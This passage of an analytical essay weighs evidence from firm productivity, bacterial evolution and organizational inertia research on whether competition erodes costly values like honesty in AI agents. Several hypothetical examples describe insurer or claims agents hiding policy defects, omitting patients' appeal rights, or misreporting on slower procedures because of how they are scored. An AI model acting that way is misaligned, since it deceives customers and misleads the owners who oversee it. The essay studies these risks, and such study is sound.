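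A commenter on the post pointed out that building something complex takes many generations of accurate copying, but a harmful change can be very simple. If one self-copying machine in a large population loses the circuit that makes it stop, a single step of selection is enough for its descendants to take over. Many adaptations that erode values are this simple. An insurer's agents, for example, need no elaborate new ability to stop mentioning the gaps in a policy. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore good evidence that competition alone will not produce sophisticated corporations, but much weaker evidence that costly scruples will survive competition.

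### Evidence from productivity growth

Established firms can also gain or lose market share every year, before a new generation of firms replaces them. Economists measure this kind of selection by splitting an industry's productivity growth into parts. An industry becomes more productive if its firms improve, if the better firms take business from the worse ones, or if new firms are better than those that close.

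Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, did this for American factories between 1977 and 1987. In the average industry, output per unit of labor, capital and materials combined rose by about 10 percent over the decade. They split the rise in two ways:

| Source of growth | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement within continuing plants | 48% | 65% |
| Market share moving to plants with higher productivity | −8% | 10% |
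| Improving plants also growing (the cross term) | 34% | not separated |
| Plants opening and closing | 26% | 25% |

Method 1 weights each plant's improvement by its market share in 1977. Method 2 uses the average of the 1977 and 1987 shares, so it is less sensitive to data errors, but it splits the cross term between the first two rows.

These categories nearly match Price's. The within and cross terms of method 1 add up to the transmission term for continuing plants, which accounts for 82 percent of the growth. The selection term for these plants is slightly negative because those that were already more productive in 1977 lost a little market share on balance. Selection did act through closures, since unproductive plants were more likely to shut.

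The within-plant share varies widely with the data. It ranged from 23 to 100 percent in the earlier studies of multifactor productivity that Foster and colleagues reviewed. By method 2, it was about 50 percent in downturns and 80 percent in upturns, so market selection seems to matter more in bad years. Annual data also hide much of the effect of closures, because plants that close within a single year employ about 2 percent of workers, while those that close within ten years employ 28 percent at the start of that period.

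Selection among firms can be weak even when turnover is high. More than one in ten American jobs disappears every year, and about as many appear, but much of this movement has little to do with which firms are more productive.

In *Corporate performances and market selection*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues examined the link between productivity and growth in Italian and French manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees. More productive firms earned clearly higher profits, which gave them the means to expand, but they grew hardly any faster. When each firm's figures were averaged over four or five years, the link was statistically indistinguishable from zero in about half of the industries. Higher profits also predicted little extra growth. These findings count against premise 1 of the equilibrium argument, that agents with more resources grow more, and against Friedman's account of selection.

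A later study, *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015), followed about 36,000 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007, using a method that attributes more of firms' growth to productivity. Productivity explained 14 to 19 percent of the variation in sales growth in the typical industry, compared with 3 to 5 percent in the earlier work. Nearly all of this came from firms growing faster when their productivity improved, rather than from firms with long-standing high productivity growing faster. Shifts of market share among existing firms contributed 10 percent of productivity growth in the typical French industry, 9 percent in the American, 6 percent in the British and −1 percent in the German, so selection was not stronger in the more market-oriented economies.

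Dosi and colleagues could not measure the opening and closing of firms, the form of selection that Foster and colleagues found mattered most. Applying these methods to a sample of firms also biases the results, as Cherniwchan and Najjar (2026) show in *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics*. They find that correcting the bias changes the results for India.

Recent work mostly agrees. *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026) finds that in China's state-owned sector between 1999 and 2008, change within surviving firms far outweighed shifts of market share and closures. In Europe, selection may even be weakening. *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025) reports that jobs move between firms less than they used to in all 19 countries studied, and that firms' hiring responds less to changes in productivity. French firms that close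 are still among the least productive, but *Productivity slowdown and firm demographics* (Alais and Scott, 2025) finds that the replacement of old firms by new ones accounted for a declining share of productivity growth between 2003 and 2022.

These studies measure productivity, which is only a rough guide to what would happen to a value that puts its holder at a competitive disadvantage. In the British data, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average is more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. If business moves so slowly toward firms with advantages that large, a firm with a 1 percent handicap is unlikely to lose business quickly.

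Markets could still select slowly against a costly rule without anyone noticing. Growth rates among the French firms have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If the rule slowed growth by 1 point a year in half of the firms, it would explain less than a thousandth of the variance in growth, and no study of this kind would detect it. The high share of growth within firms isn't reassuring either, because it shows that managers and owners change what their firms do much faster than the market replaces the firms, and they could drop a costly rule in the same way.

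### Bacteria on an antibiotic plate

Selection can be very fast under the right conditions. In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) built a dish 120 centimeters long and 60 wide and filled it with bands of jelly whose antibiotic concentration rose toward the middle. They put the gut bacterium *E. coli* in the outer bands, which had no antibiotic. The bacteria used up the food there and spread until they reached a concentration that stopped their growth. They stayed at that border until a resistant mutant appeared. Its descendants spread into the next band, and the process repeated.

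With the drug trimethoprim, the bacteria took 10 days to cover the plate, and samples from the strongest band could withstand 10,000 times the dose that had stopped their ancestors. With ciprofloxacin, resistance rose 100,000-fold in 12 days. A later paper, *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, reports an experiment with ampicillin on the same kind of plate. The bacteria reached the strongest band within 9 days, and their resistance rose more than 400-fold.

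In the removal formula, s is usually a few percent, but here the penalty for lacking resistance was close to total, since a bacterium without enough resistance left no descendants in the next band. A resistant mutant only had to be the first to enter an area full of food, rather than outgrow its neighbors over hundreds of generations. The bacteria also divide quickly and copy their DNA almost perfectly, and the large plate held enough of them to supply many mutations.

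AI agents would face similar selection if buyers refused to deal with any agent that held a certain value. A company that accepted only agents willing to hide a product's defects would exclude honest ones immediately, whereas an agent that lost only 1 percent of its sales could last for centuries.

The bacteria also needed the dose to rise in small enough steps. When Baym and colleagues placed the highest dose directly beside the drug-free region, partly resistant mutants appeared at the border but did not advance. Adding a band with an intermediate dose between the two regions allowed the bacteria to adapt, unless that dose was too high. This is an example of premise 4 of the equilibrium argument, since even very strong selection failed to produce adaptation when no intermediate step gave an advantage.

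In the trimethoprim experiments, having more mutations did not make bacteria evolve resistance much faster. A fault in the machinery that corrects DNA copying errors arose independently at least six times, and bacteria with the fault accumulated many more mutations. But they reached the highest dose at about the same time as the others, and most of their extra mutations seem to have made no difference to resistance.

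The fittest bacteria also did not always lead the advance. Resistance often slowed growth, which later mutations restored. Many of the bacteria with these later mutations were also more resistant than those at the front, but they had appeared behind it, where their relatives had eaten the food and blocked the way. When Baym and colleagues moved three of these trapped mutants ahead of the front by hand, all three grew at a dose that the leading bacteria could not survive.

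## Why organizations resist change

The owners of an honest insurer could drop its rule against deception within a week, while competition might take centuries to drive the company out of the market. This comparison assumes that companies can change when they want to, but one school of sociologists doubts that they can easily change their central features. If the same is true of AI agents, then deliberate change, the quickest way for a population to lose its values, is harder than it seems.

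Organizational ecology studies how whole populations of organizations, such as a country's newspapers or breweries, change over time. Hannan and Freeman (1977) proposed it in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* as an alternative to the dominant view that organizations adapt to their surroundings. According to Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, its classical claim is that organizations face strong pressure to stay as they were when founded, so populations change mainly because new organizations open and old ones close. For example, a country's press might shift from party papers to commercial ones even though hardly any paper switches. In Price's equation, this means the selection term is large and the transmission term is small.

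The 1977 paper gave several reasons for this inertia. *Organizational Ecology*, an overview of the field, lists among them past investment in equipment, managers' limited information and the balance of power inside the organization. A firm would compete better without these obstacles. In 1984 Hannan and Freeman added the more surprising argument that competition itself makes organizations hard to change.

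### How competition could produce inertia

Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, set out the 1984 argument before testing it. Formal organizations have two advantages over looser groups of people. They are reliable, meaning they deliver what they promised, on time and at the expected quality. They are also accountable, meaning they can document how they used their resources and which rules led to a decision.

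Customers, investors and staff may value reliability and accountability more than efficiency. Eastern, an American airline, guaranteed a seat to every passenger on its shuttle service. On June 12, 1961, it sent out an extra aircraft for a single passenger who did not fit on the scheduled flight. The publicity more than made up for the money it lost on the extra flight. Accountability matters most when a service is risky. A hospital has to be able to show that its doctors followed accepted procedures, even if the patient does not recover.

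To perform consistently, an organization has to reproduce the same roles, routines and lines of authority every day. It does this by writing down its goals and standardizing its work. These practices also make it hard to change, because people learn the routines, come to depend on their positions and defend both. Competition that favors reliable organizations therefore also favors organizations that are hard to change.

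Reliability and inertia are thus linked, so selection can increase inertia even if nobody benefits from it. Most frictions should weaken as competition grows fiercer. A firm with lazy managers, for example, is more likely to fail when its rivals are good. Inertia that is linked to reliability would instead grow stronger, because the organizations that win customers are also the hardest to change.

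Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to increase with age, as routines settle, and with size, as large organizations rely more on formal roles and controls. They defined an organization as having high inertia if it reorganizes much more slowly than conditions around it change. By this definition, a company that reorganizes every five years is inert in a market that changes every year, but not in one that changes once in a generation. The same company can become inert if its market starts to change faster.

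### What happens when an organization changes its core

The theory separates an organization's core features from its peripheral ones. The core is its stated goals, its forms of authority, its main technology and its marketing strategy in a broad sense, including the kinds of customers it serves. Peripheral features, such as joint ventures and mergers with similar companies, protect the core or connect it to the outside world. Hannan and Freeman expected peripheral change to be common and fairly safe, and core change to be rare and dangerous.

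New organizations fail more often than old ones, a pattern sociologists call the liability of newness. Their staff are still learning their roles, and they have to win customers from established competitors. An organization that changes its core breaks the routines that made it reliable, so its risk of failure rises back to that of a new organization.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a new insurer has a 10 percent chance of failing in its first year, and that the yearly risk then falls by one percentage point a year until it settles at 4 percent. An established insurer, already at 4 percent, drops its honesty rule so that it can grow by 10 percent a year instead of 9. If this resets its risk to that of a new company, its chance of surviving the next six years falls from 78 to 63 percent. The faster growth would take about 25 years to bring its expected size back to what it would have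 been under the old rule. Owners who wanted growth would therefore do better to keep the rule unless they planned decades ahead.

But dropping the rule may not be a core change. It would be if the insurer advertises its honesty and attracts customers who care about it, because the rule is then part of both its goals and its marketing strategy. If the rule is just one line in the sales agents' instructions, and customers have never heard of it, the company can delete it with little disruption. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect an organization to keep values that aren't part of its core.

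The liability of newness is also less certain than the example assumes. Singh and Lumsden conclude that most of the evidence supports it, but note that differences among organizations could produce the same pattern. If fragile organizations fail first, the survivors' average risk falls with age, even if no single organization has become safer. In that case, organizations gain no safety from age that a core change could take away.

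### Intricacy and opacity

Hannan later worked with fellow sociologists László Pólos and Glenn Carroll to turn the theory into formal proofs. They treat reorganization as a cascade, in which a change in one unit forces changes in the units connected to it, which then force changes in others. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (2002), they derive that a change raises the risk of failure more when it is more significant for the organization's structure and culture, and that the risk keeps rising the longer the reorganization lasts.

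Intricacy and opacity make cascades of change in an organization worse. Intricacy is the degree to which a change in one unit requires changes in others. Opacity is the degree to which people in the organization cannot see these dependencies in advance.

Reorganizing is dangerous when an organization's parts are closely connected and managers cannot see all the connections. Suppose each change forces an average of half a further change. One initial change then leads to a total of two, counting the first, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on adds up to 2. If each change forces an average of 0.9 of a further change, the total is ten. Managers who see only half of the connections would expect about 1.3 changes in the first case and 1.8 in the second. In the second case, a reorganization that they planned to finish in two months could take most of a year.

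The main theorem in *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2004) is that selection favors inertia. As time passes and organizations fail, the median survivor in a closed population is harder and harder to change. Further theorems state that this selection is stronger when organizations are more intricate and more opaque, and weaker when they have more cultural asperity, meaning a stricter culture about which arrangements are acceptable.

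In this argument, inertia helps when leaders cannot foresee all the further changes that one change will set off. They then start some changes that they would have avoided if they had known how disruptive these would be. An organization in which it is hard to start a change makes this mistake less often and so tends to outlive others. If leaders could foresee the consequences, they would make only the changes that were worth the disruption, and resistance to change would be less useful.

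The theorem also assumes a closed population, meaning one with no newcomers. Real industries receive a steady supply of young organizations that have not yet had time to become rigid. The theorem therefore describes what happens to the members of an existing group, and the average rigidity of a whole industry could stay the same.

### Whether core change is dangerous in practice

Kelly and Amburgey tested the 1984 theory on American airlines, which face strong pressure to be both reliable and accountable. From 1938 until October 24, 1978, a federal board decided who could enter the industry and what airlines could charge. Kelly and Amburgey followed 136 airlines from mid-1962 to mid-1985 and recorded four kinds of strategic change. An airline could start carrying several products, such as passengers, mail and freight, or go back to one. It could also widen or narrow the range of other businesses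 it owned.

They then estimated how deregulation and an airline's age, size and earlier changes affected the rate of each kind of change, and whether those earlier changes affected its risk of failure. The data contained 89 changes and 62 failures.

None of the four kinds of change had a statistically significant effect on failure. Two of the estimates pointed toward a higher risk and two toward a lower one. Kelly and Amburgey conclude that the theory needs substantial modification, but their estimates are imprecise. If they are read as effects on the logarithm of the failure rate, as in the model, the 95 percent confidence intervals for two of the four kinds of change include a doubling of the rate. The results are therefore only weak evidence that these changes did not raise the risk of failure.

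The airlines may also be a poor test of the claim that change resets the risk of failure, because they may have had no advantage from age to lose. Older airlines were no less likely to fail than younger ones, although missing records from before 1926 make this finding uncertain.

After deregulation in 1978, airlines became less likely to change the range of businesses they owned, and no more likely to change what they carried. Kelly and Amburgey count this against the theory, which they read as predicting more change when the environment changes. Yet an industry that hardly alters its strategy after forty years of regulation end seems to fit Hannan and Freeman's definition of inertia. The study also did not count some of the largest changes airlines made in those years, including frequent-flyer programs, new labor agreements and routes through a central hub, so the airlines may have adapted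 a great deal while keeping the same mix of products.

The clearest finding was momentum, meaning that for all four kinds of change, an airline that had made that kind of change before was more likely to make it again. Organizations may resist a new direction but continue easily in one they have already taken. This could speed up the loss of values, since a company that has relaxed one rule might find it easier to relax the next.

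Earlier studies that Kelly and Amburgey review also had mixed results. Among voluntary organizations, changing sponsor or service area raised the risk of failure, but changing goals or structure did not. Among California savings and loan associations, three kinds of core change raised the risk and five had no clear effect. Across these two studies and the airline study, five of the sixteen kinds of core change raised the risk of failure.

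The theory found more support in a much larger dataset. *Resetting The Clock* (Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett, 1993) examined 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. When a newspaper changed, its risk of failure rose immediately, as did its likelihood of making another change of the same type. Both effects faded with time, and the consequences of a change also depended on when in the newspaper's life it happened.

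This pattern may explain why the airline study found no effect. Kelly and Amburgey counted all the changes an airline had ever made, so a change from fifteen years ago counted as much as one from last month. If the danger fades, such a count mixes a few risky recent changes with many old ones that no longer matter. The fading also limits how well inertia can protect a costly value, because a company that survives the disruption keeps whatever it gained by dropping the value.

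The Finnish result has another possible explanation. Struggling newspapers are probably more likely to try something new, and some of those that failed soon after a change might have failed anyway. This would explain why the risk of failure jumps at the time of the change and then declines about as well as disruption does.

In a 1995 review, William Barnett and Glenn Carroll found the evidence on organizational change fragmentary and sometimes contradictory. They proposed separating the process of a change, meaning the disruption of getting from one arrangement to another, from its content, meaning the difference between the two arrangements. An insurer that replaces its branch offices with a website might go bankrupt during the switch, even if the new business would have been much better. A study that measures only the total effect could find harm in one industry and benefit in another,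 even if the disruption was equally bad in both.

Dobrev, Kim and Carroll (2003), in *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, applied this distinction to American car makers between 1885 and 1981. After allowing for how favorable a firm's new technological position in the market was, they found that the process of changing position still raised the risk of failure. They add that most later studies agree that core change makes failure more likely, at least while the change is under way.

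Dobrev and colleagues also point out that researchers disagree about what the core is. One study treats replacing a chief executive as peripheral, while another treats replacing a newspaper's editor-in-chief as core. Dobrev and colleagues suggest measuring how "core" a change is by the number of unplanned changes it sets off. This measure is closer to the theory's mechanism, but nobody can count the unplanned changes until the reorganization is over. If researchers call a change "core" only after it proves disruptive, the claim that core changes are disruptive becomes true by definition.

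### Age and the speed of change

The evidence that organizations become slower to change with age is also mixed. Singh and Lumsden report that airlines and business periodicals changed less often as they grew older, and that older health maintenance organizations, which provide prepaid medical care, took longer to become for-profit. Daycare centers changed most at two separate stages of life. Semiconductor companies moved further from their original strategies as they aged, but so would any company that kept changing at a constant rate.

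A study of voluntary organizations may help explain why the results differ. In the initial analysis, every feature seemed to change more often as the organizations aged. With the time since the last change held constant, core features such as the sponsor changed less often with age, while peripheral ones such as the chief executive changed more often.

Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos (2015), in *Age-Related Structural Inertia*, define inertia more exactly. They describe an organization's structure as a list of features and measure its speed of change by the number of features that differ from one period to the next. An organization has age-related inertia if its maximum possible speed keeps falling as it ages. Unlike the 1984 definition, this one does not depend on how fast the environment changes.

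They also propose a cause, which is that people resist changes to arrangements they have lived with for a long time. How long someone has lived with an arrangement is limited by how long they have worked there and how long the arrangement has existed, and both are zero in a new organization. If new people replace a random fifth of the staff every year, average tenure is 0.8 years after one year and 1.4 after two, and it approaches 4 years. As people grow used to the arrangements, they resist change more, so the arrangements last longer and people grow still more used to them.

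In this model, the speed of change need not fall to zero. If half the staff left every year, the average time in the organization would never exceed one year, and resistance would stay low. The model also implies that an organization that changes less than it could, even for one period, is slower afterwards than it would otherwise have been. Frequent small changes might therefore help an organization stay flexible, although Le Mens and colleagues cite evidence that firms with a long history of small improvements are particularly bad at core changes.

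They tested the prediction on 440 observations of 61 biotechnology firms between 1987 and 1994. They recorded which of 2,458 technical categories each patent's citations fell into, then measured how far each firm's collection of patents moved each year. When they compared each firm with itself at earlier ages, the estimated speed fell from 8.5 at founding to 3.8 at age five and 0.4 at age ten, leaving aside the firm's size and number of patents.

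Each firm ages as the calendar year advances, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of aging from an industry-wide slowdown. A second analysis compares firms within the same year and shows a gentler decline, from 3.9 at founding to 2.3 at age five and 1.2 at age ten.

The measure of speed also makes a decline more likely, because it is an average over all the patents a firm owns, and the old ones count as not having moved. A new patent that differs from the old ones in ten categories gives a speed of 5 if the firm had one patent before, but only 1 if it had nine. A firm could always produce equally original patents and still appear to slow down. Le Mens and colleagues control for the number of patents and report that the result holds with other measures of speed. They present the analysis mainly as a demonstration of their method. An earlier study of the same firms found that older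 firms patented more but stayed closer to their own previous work, which fits the idea that they keep moving but seldom in a new direction.

### Which parts of the theory hold up

In the American factories that Foster and colleagues studied, most productivity growth came from improvement within plants that stayed open. Populations of organizations therefore do not always change mainly through founding and failure, and organizations can evidently adapt a good deal without changing their goals or forms of authority.

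The claim that core change is dangerous for a while has better support, mainly from studies of newspapers and car makers. It doesn't hold for every kind of change or every industry, and the danger may be overstated because troubled firms are more willing to change. The evidence also favors a modest version of the claim about age, in which core features settle as organizations age while peripheral ones keep changing.

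The idea that competition produces inertia by rewarding reliability is the most relevant to AI and has the least direct support. To test it, researchers would need to measure how reliable organizations are, then show that the more reliable ones survive longer and find it harder to change. The studies of airlines, newspapers and car makers measured changes and failures instead. The idea predicts a higher risk of failure after a change, but lost reliability is only one of several possible causes of that higher risk.

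### AI agents that others rely on

Some causes of inertia in organizations would not apply to AI agents. A developer can retrain an agent without the resistance that comes from employees protecting their jobs and habits, and an agent need not become slower to change as it ages. But demand for reliability could still slow change, because customers could want reliability from software as much as from an airline.

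Suppose an insurer's agents handle claims for hundreds of hospitals. The hospitals' staff learn which questions the agents answer well, and their software expects replies in a certain format. A regulator has tested and approved one version of the agents, and other companies have adjusted their own agents to work with it. Every update puts these arrangements at risk, so a hospital may prefer an agent that is slightly worse than the latest one but always predictable. Developers who seldom change their agents would then win business, for the reason Hannan and Freeman gave in 1984.

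This could preserve a value that puts its holder at a slight disadvantage. If dropping the honesty rule would raise sales by 1 percent but require a new approval and unsettle every partner, the insurer might well keep the rule. The values that agents have when others first rely on them could then last a long time. Singh and Lumsden describe a similar idea from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who proposed in 1965 that organizations keep features of their founding period throughout their lives.

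But inertia protects bad habits as well as good ones, and it protects only behavior that somebody relies on. Hospitals would notice at once if the agents began to answer in a different form, but they might not notice if the agents stopped telling patients about a right to appeal. A developer could leave everything that customers check unchanged and make the agents less honest everywhere else.

The inertia of existing agents also doesn't stop anyone from building new ones. In organizational ecology, populations change by replacement because individual organizations are rigid. A new company could offer deceptive agents from the start, with no old routines to disrupt. It would still face the liability of newness, because it would have to win the trust that established agents already have. This would slow the loss of honesty but not prevent it.

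The main objection to the comparison is that developers can easily change software and undo the change. They can test a copy of an agent before release, give the new version to 1 percent of customers, and restore the old one within minutes if something goes wrong. A newspaper cannot publish its old and new versions side by side, and if the new one fails, it may not get its readers back. By the reasoning of Hannan and colleagues, a reorganization that takes minutes should add little risk. Testing also makes up for poor foresight, because developers don't have to predict problems that a test will reveal. Fast reorganization and easy testing both weaken selection for inertia.

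Restoring an AI agent's old version may not restore customers' trust, the money they lost or the regulator's approval. Rolling back also works only if the harm shows up quickly. A patient who did not hear about the right to appeal may find out years later, if ever. By then the hospitals will have adjusted to the new version, so going back would itself be disruptive. Tests can also miss harm, because a neural network's behaviors depend on many of the same internal settings, and retraining one behavior can alter another that nobody thought to test. Such an agent is intricate and opaque, even if its developer can update it quickly.

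How much inertia remains therefore depends on the agent's work. An agent that writes advertisements gets clear results within hours, and hardly anyone else has to adjust when it changes. Its developer can try a less honest version and keep it the next day if it sells more. An agent that settles claims for hundreds of hospitals is much harder to change, because most of the further changes required would be in organizations its developer does not control.

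## Why firms do not copy better practice

A company that can change easily still has to know which change would help. Premise 4 of the equilibrium argument assumes that each step helps and that the agents or their makers can see this. Yet large gaps in efficiency persist for years between factories that make the same product. If firms knew which changes would help, the worse factories should copy the better ones until all were about equally efficient.

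### How far apart competing firms are

Economists usually measure a factory's efficiency by its total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given combination of labor, machinery and materials. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile with the same measured inputs. In industries where the gap is one standard deviation wider than average, the ratio is about 2.3.

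Productivity gaps between producers also persist. Each year a producer typically keeps 60 to 80 percent of its lead or deficit from the year before. At that rate, if nothing else kept producers apart, a lead would halve in 1.4 to 3.1 years. The true time is probably longer, because random errors in the yearly data make leads seem to fade faster than they do. Klenow (2022) also lists persistence among the main facts about productivity differences.

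Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, found wider gaps in the two poorer countries:

| Country and year | Revenue productivity, 90th percentile relative to 10th | Physical productivity, 75th percentile relative to 25th |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1994 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| China, 2005 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| United States, 1997 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Physical productivity is the quantity a plant makes from a given amount of inputs. Revenue productivity is that quantity times the price the plant charges. In Hsieh and Klenow's model, all plants in an industry would have the same revenue productivity if nothing distorted the market, because an efficient plant would expand until its falling price canceled its advantage. A wide spread in revenue productivity therefore suggests that labor and capital are in the wrong plants, perhaps because state banks lend at low rates to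 firms with political connections. Allocating labor and capital as well as the United States does would raise manufacturing productivity by an estimated 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India.

The figures on revenue productivity are thus mostly evidence about premise 1, that agents with more resources grow more. They show good firms failing to grow, which can happen even when everyone knows what the good firms do. Physical productivity is more relevant to copying, but Hsieh and Klenow had to infer it from revenue and an assumption about how customers respond to price. Their measure also counts a better or more varied product as higher productivity.

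Measured gaps depend heavily on the method. The American ratio is 1.92 in Syverson's figures and 3.3 in Hsieh and Klenow's. The difference is probably partly because Hsieh and Klenow use value added, which is sales minus purchased materials. Suppose two plants have the same workers and machines and each buys $60 of materials, but one sells its output for $100 and the other for $120. The second plant's output is 1.2 times the first's, but its value added is 1.5 times as large ($60 versus $40).

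Errors in the data also widen measured productivity gaps. When Hsieh and Klenow discarded the most extreme 2 percent of plants at each end instead of 1 percent, the estimated gain from removing all differences in revenue productivity fell from 87 to 69 percent in China and from 128 to 106 percent in India. Foster, Grim and colleagues (2015) compared common ways of estimating productivity in American plants. The size of the differences varied with the method, but they remained large.

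Productivity is also a residual, so it includes anything unmeasured that raises output, such as more skilled workers. A ratio of 1.92 therefore doesn't mean that the worse plant could nearly double its output by copying the better one. But differences in product quality cannot explain the whole gap. Hsieh and Klenow cite a study of a dozen American industries with nearly uniform products, where the standard deviation of physical productivity was about 0.22 on a logarithmic scale. If productivity follows a bell curve on that scale, the plant at the 90th percentile makes about 1.8 times as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th.

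Several things could stop the worse plant from catching up. Its managers may not know that a better practice exists, or may know of it but doubt that it would pay. They may see a rival succeed but be unable to tell which of its practices is responsible. Or the owners may want to change, but employees who would lose from the change may block it.

### Management advice for Indian textile plants

To find out whether managers lack information, researchers have to give it to some of them and not to others. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues did this with large textile firms near Mumbai in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). Consultants spent a month examining each of 20 plants. They then spent four more months at 14 of the plants, chosen at random, helping managers introduce some of 38 standard practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and keeping track of stock. The other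 six plants served as controls.

Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year, as quality and efficiency improved and the plants held less inventory. Within three years the firms that received help had opened more plants. Profit rose by an estimated $300,000 per plant per year, while the consulting would have cost about $250,000 at market prices. Twenty plants is a small sample, but Bloom and colleagues had weekly records for each over a long period.

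*Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, gives lack of information as the most important reason the owners had forgone so much profit, but calls the evidence speculative. Managers often didn't know that less common practices existed, such as daily factory meetings or written operating procedures. They did know of simple practices like measuring defects, but apparently thought these would not raise profits.

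Ignorance of a better practice is easier to cure than disbelief in it, because disbelief can stop managers from collecting the evidence that would change their minds. A manager who thinks recording defects is a waste of time doesn't record them, so he never sees in the factory's accounts how much they cost.

Competition had not driven out the badly managed firms either, because owners' time limited how far a well-managed firm could expand. Owners feared theft and were reluctant to let anyone outside the family run a plant. The number of male family members predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did.

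Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The plants that had received help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the control plants. The firms most often blamed managers leaving and directors lacking time. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread between firms.

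That last finding is evidence against the idea that one successful example is enough. It also suggests that AI agents would remove the barriers within a firm, because the knowledge of an agent that runs a plant stays there when a manager resigns, and the firm can install the same agent in every plant it owns. The barrier between firms would remain, unless both firms buy their agents from the same developer.

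Lack of awareness is probably the easiest of these obstacles for AI to overcome. A language model's training text covers far more business practices than any textile manager has read about, and a manager can get suggestions from it at almost no cost. The manager may still not believe them.

### Not knowing which part does the work

*Uncertain Imitability* (Lippman and Rumelt, 1982) showed that differences in efficiency between firms can last even if every firm is rational and anyone may enter the industry. In its model, a new firm learns how efficient it is only after paying an entry cost it cannot recover. Nobody can tell beforehand which features lead to low costs, and even successful firms may not know why they succeeded. Inefficient firms leave, and new firms stop entering once the average entrant would no longer earn back the entry cost.

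Suppose building a factory costs $1 million, and the factory has a one in ten chance of being worth $8 million and is otherwise worthless. The average factory is worth $800,000, less than it costs, so no one enters, even though the owner of an existing good factory turned $1 million into $8 million. If rivals could see what made that factory good, they would build copies for $1 million each until competition removed the extra profit.

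Direct evidence for this mechanism is hard to collect, because researchers usually cannot see the cause of a firm's success any better than its rivals can. The Indian experiment shows that the problem isn't universal. The consultants introduced a bundle of 38 known practices, and the bundle worked. The experiment does not show which practices mattered most, but the plants didn't need to know, because they could copy the whole bundle.

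This matters for AI agents because a rival without access to a successful agent's software must guess which features to imitate. Suppose an insurer that is honest, settles claims fast and charges low prices grows quickly. A competitor might copy the speed and the prices but not the honesty, even if customers came for the honesty. Uncertain imitability can therefore slow the spread of good conduct as well as bad.

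Language models may be better at finding examples to follow than at judging them. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 journal issue on AI and business strategy, describes a study in which Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared how people and eight language models found past cases that fit a business problem. People often overlooked valid analogies, which the models rarely did. However, the models often added coherent analogies that didn't fit, a mistake people rarely made. A firm that relied on such a model would hear of many more practices, but would need another way to find out which ones suited its circumstances.

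### Employees who lose from a change

Sialkot, Pakistan, makes a large share of the world's soccer balls. Workers there use metal dies to cut pentagons and hexagons from sheets of artificial leather, and other workers stitch the pieces together. David Atkin and colleagues designed a die that fits the pentagons more closely together on the sheet (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017). The die reduces total costs by about 1 percent. Profit margins in the industry average about 8 percent, so this would raise profits by roughly a tenth.

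Thirty-five firms chosen at random received the die, but only five were using it fifteen months later. Lack of knowledge could not be why the others did not adopt it, since the firms had also seen a demonstration.

Atkin and colleagues suspected that the way firms paid their workers discouraged adoption of the new die. Most firms paid cutters by the piece, so a cutter gained nothing by wasting less material. The new die also slowed cutters down while they learned to use it, which reduced their pay. Some cutters told the owner that the die didn't work well, and owners who relied on their cutters for technical advice had little reason to doubt them.

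A second experiment tested this idea. In a random subset of the firms with the die, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use it. The offer raised adoption significantly, although the sum was small compared with the firm's potential gain. The demonstration may also have convinced owners who had doubted the die, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the bonus from that of better information. In Sialkot, incentives and information were closely connected anyway, because the owners got their information from workers who had a reason to distort it.

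AI agents have no wages to protect, but a company could recreate the problem through how it scores them. If an insurer trains its agents to handle as many calls as possible per hour, they may learn to report unfavorably on any procedure that takes longer. Employees will also remain a source of distortion as long as owners ask them whether an AI system could do their jobs.

### Polaroid and the digital camera

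Polaroid invented the camera that prints its own pictures, sold it cheaply and made its profit on the film. Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti describe its failure in *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (2000). Polaroid was slow to sell digital cameras, but not to develop the technology. By 1989 it was spending 42 percent of its research budget on digital imaging, and in 1992 it had a working digital camera prototype with a much higher resolution than most rivals could offer. It did not put a digital camera on sale until 1996, when more than 40 other companies were already selling them. It filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

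Tripsas and Gavetti trace the delay to the beliefs of Polaroid's senior managers. The managers willingly funded long-term research, but they were convinced that the money in photography came from film and that customers would always want a physical print. Engineers who proposed a camera without film had to explain where the profit would come from, and no answer satisfied managers used to the profit margins on film. Structural inertia alone does not explain the delay, since the laboratories had readily moved into a new field.

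A single case can't show how common such mistakes are, and writers on business tend to choose cases that ended badly. The managers' doubts were reasonable, since digital cameras did turn out to be less profitable than instant film. Their worse mistake was to expect the film business to last. The company's results could not correct this in time, because they showed only how well film was selling, and for years it sold well.

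### AI agents that learn only from what they try

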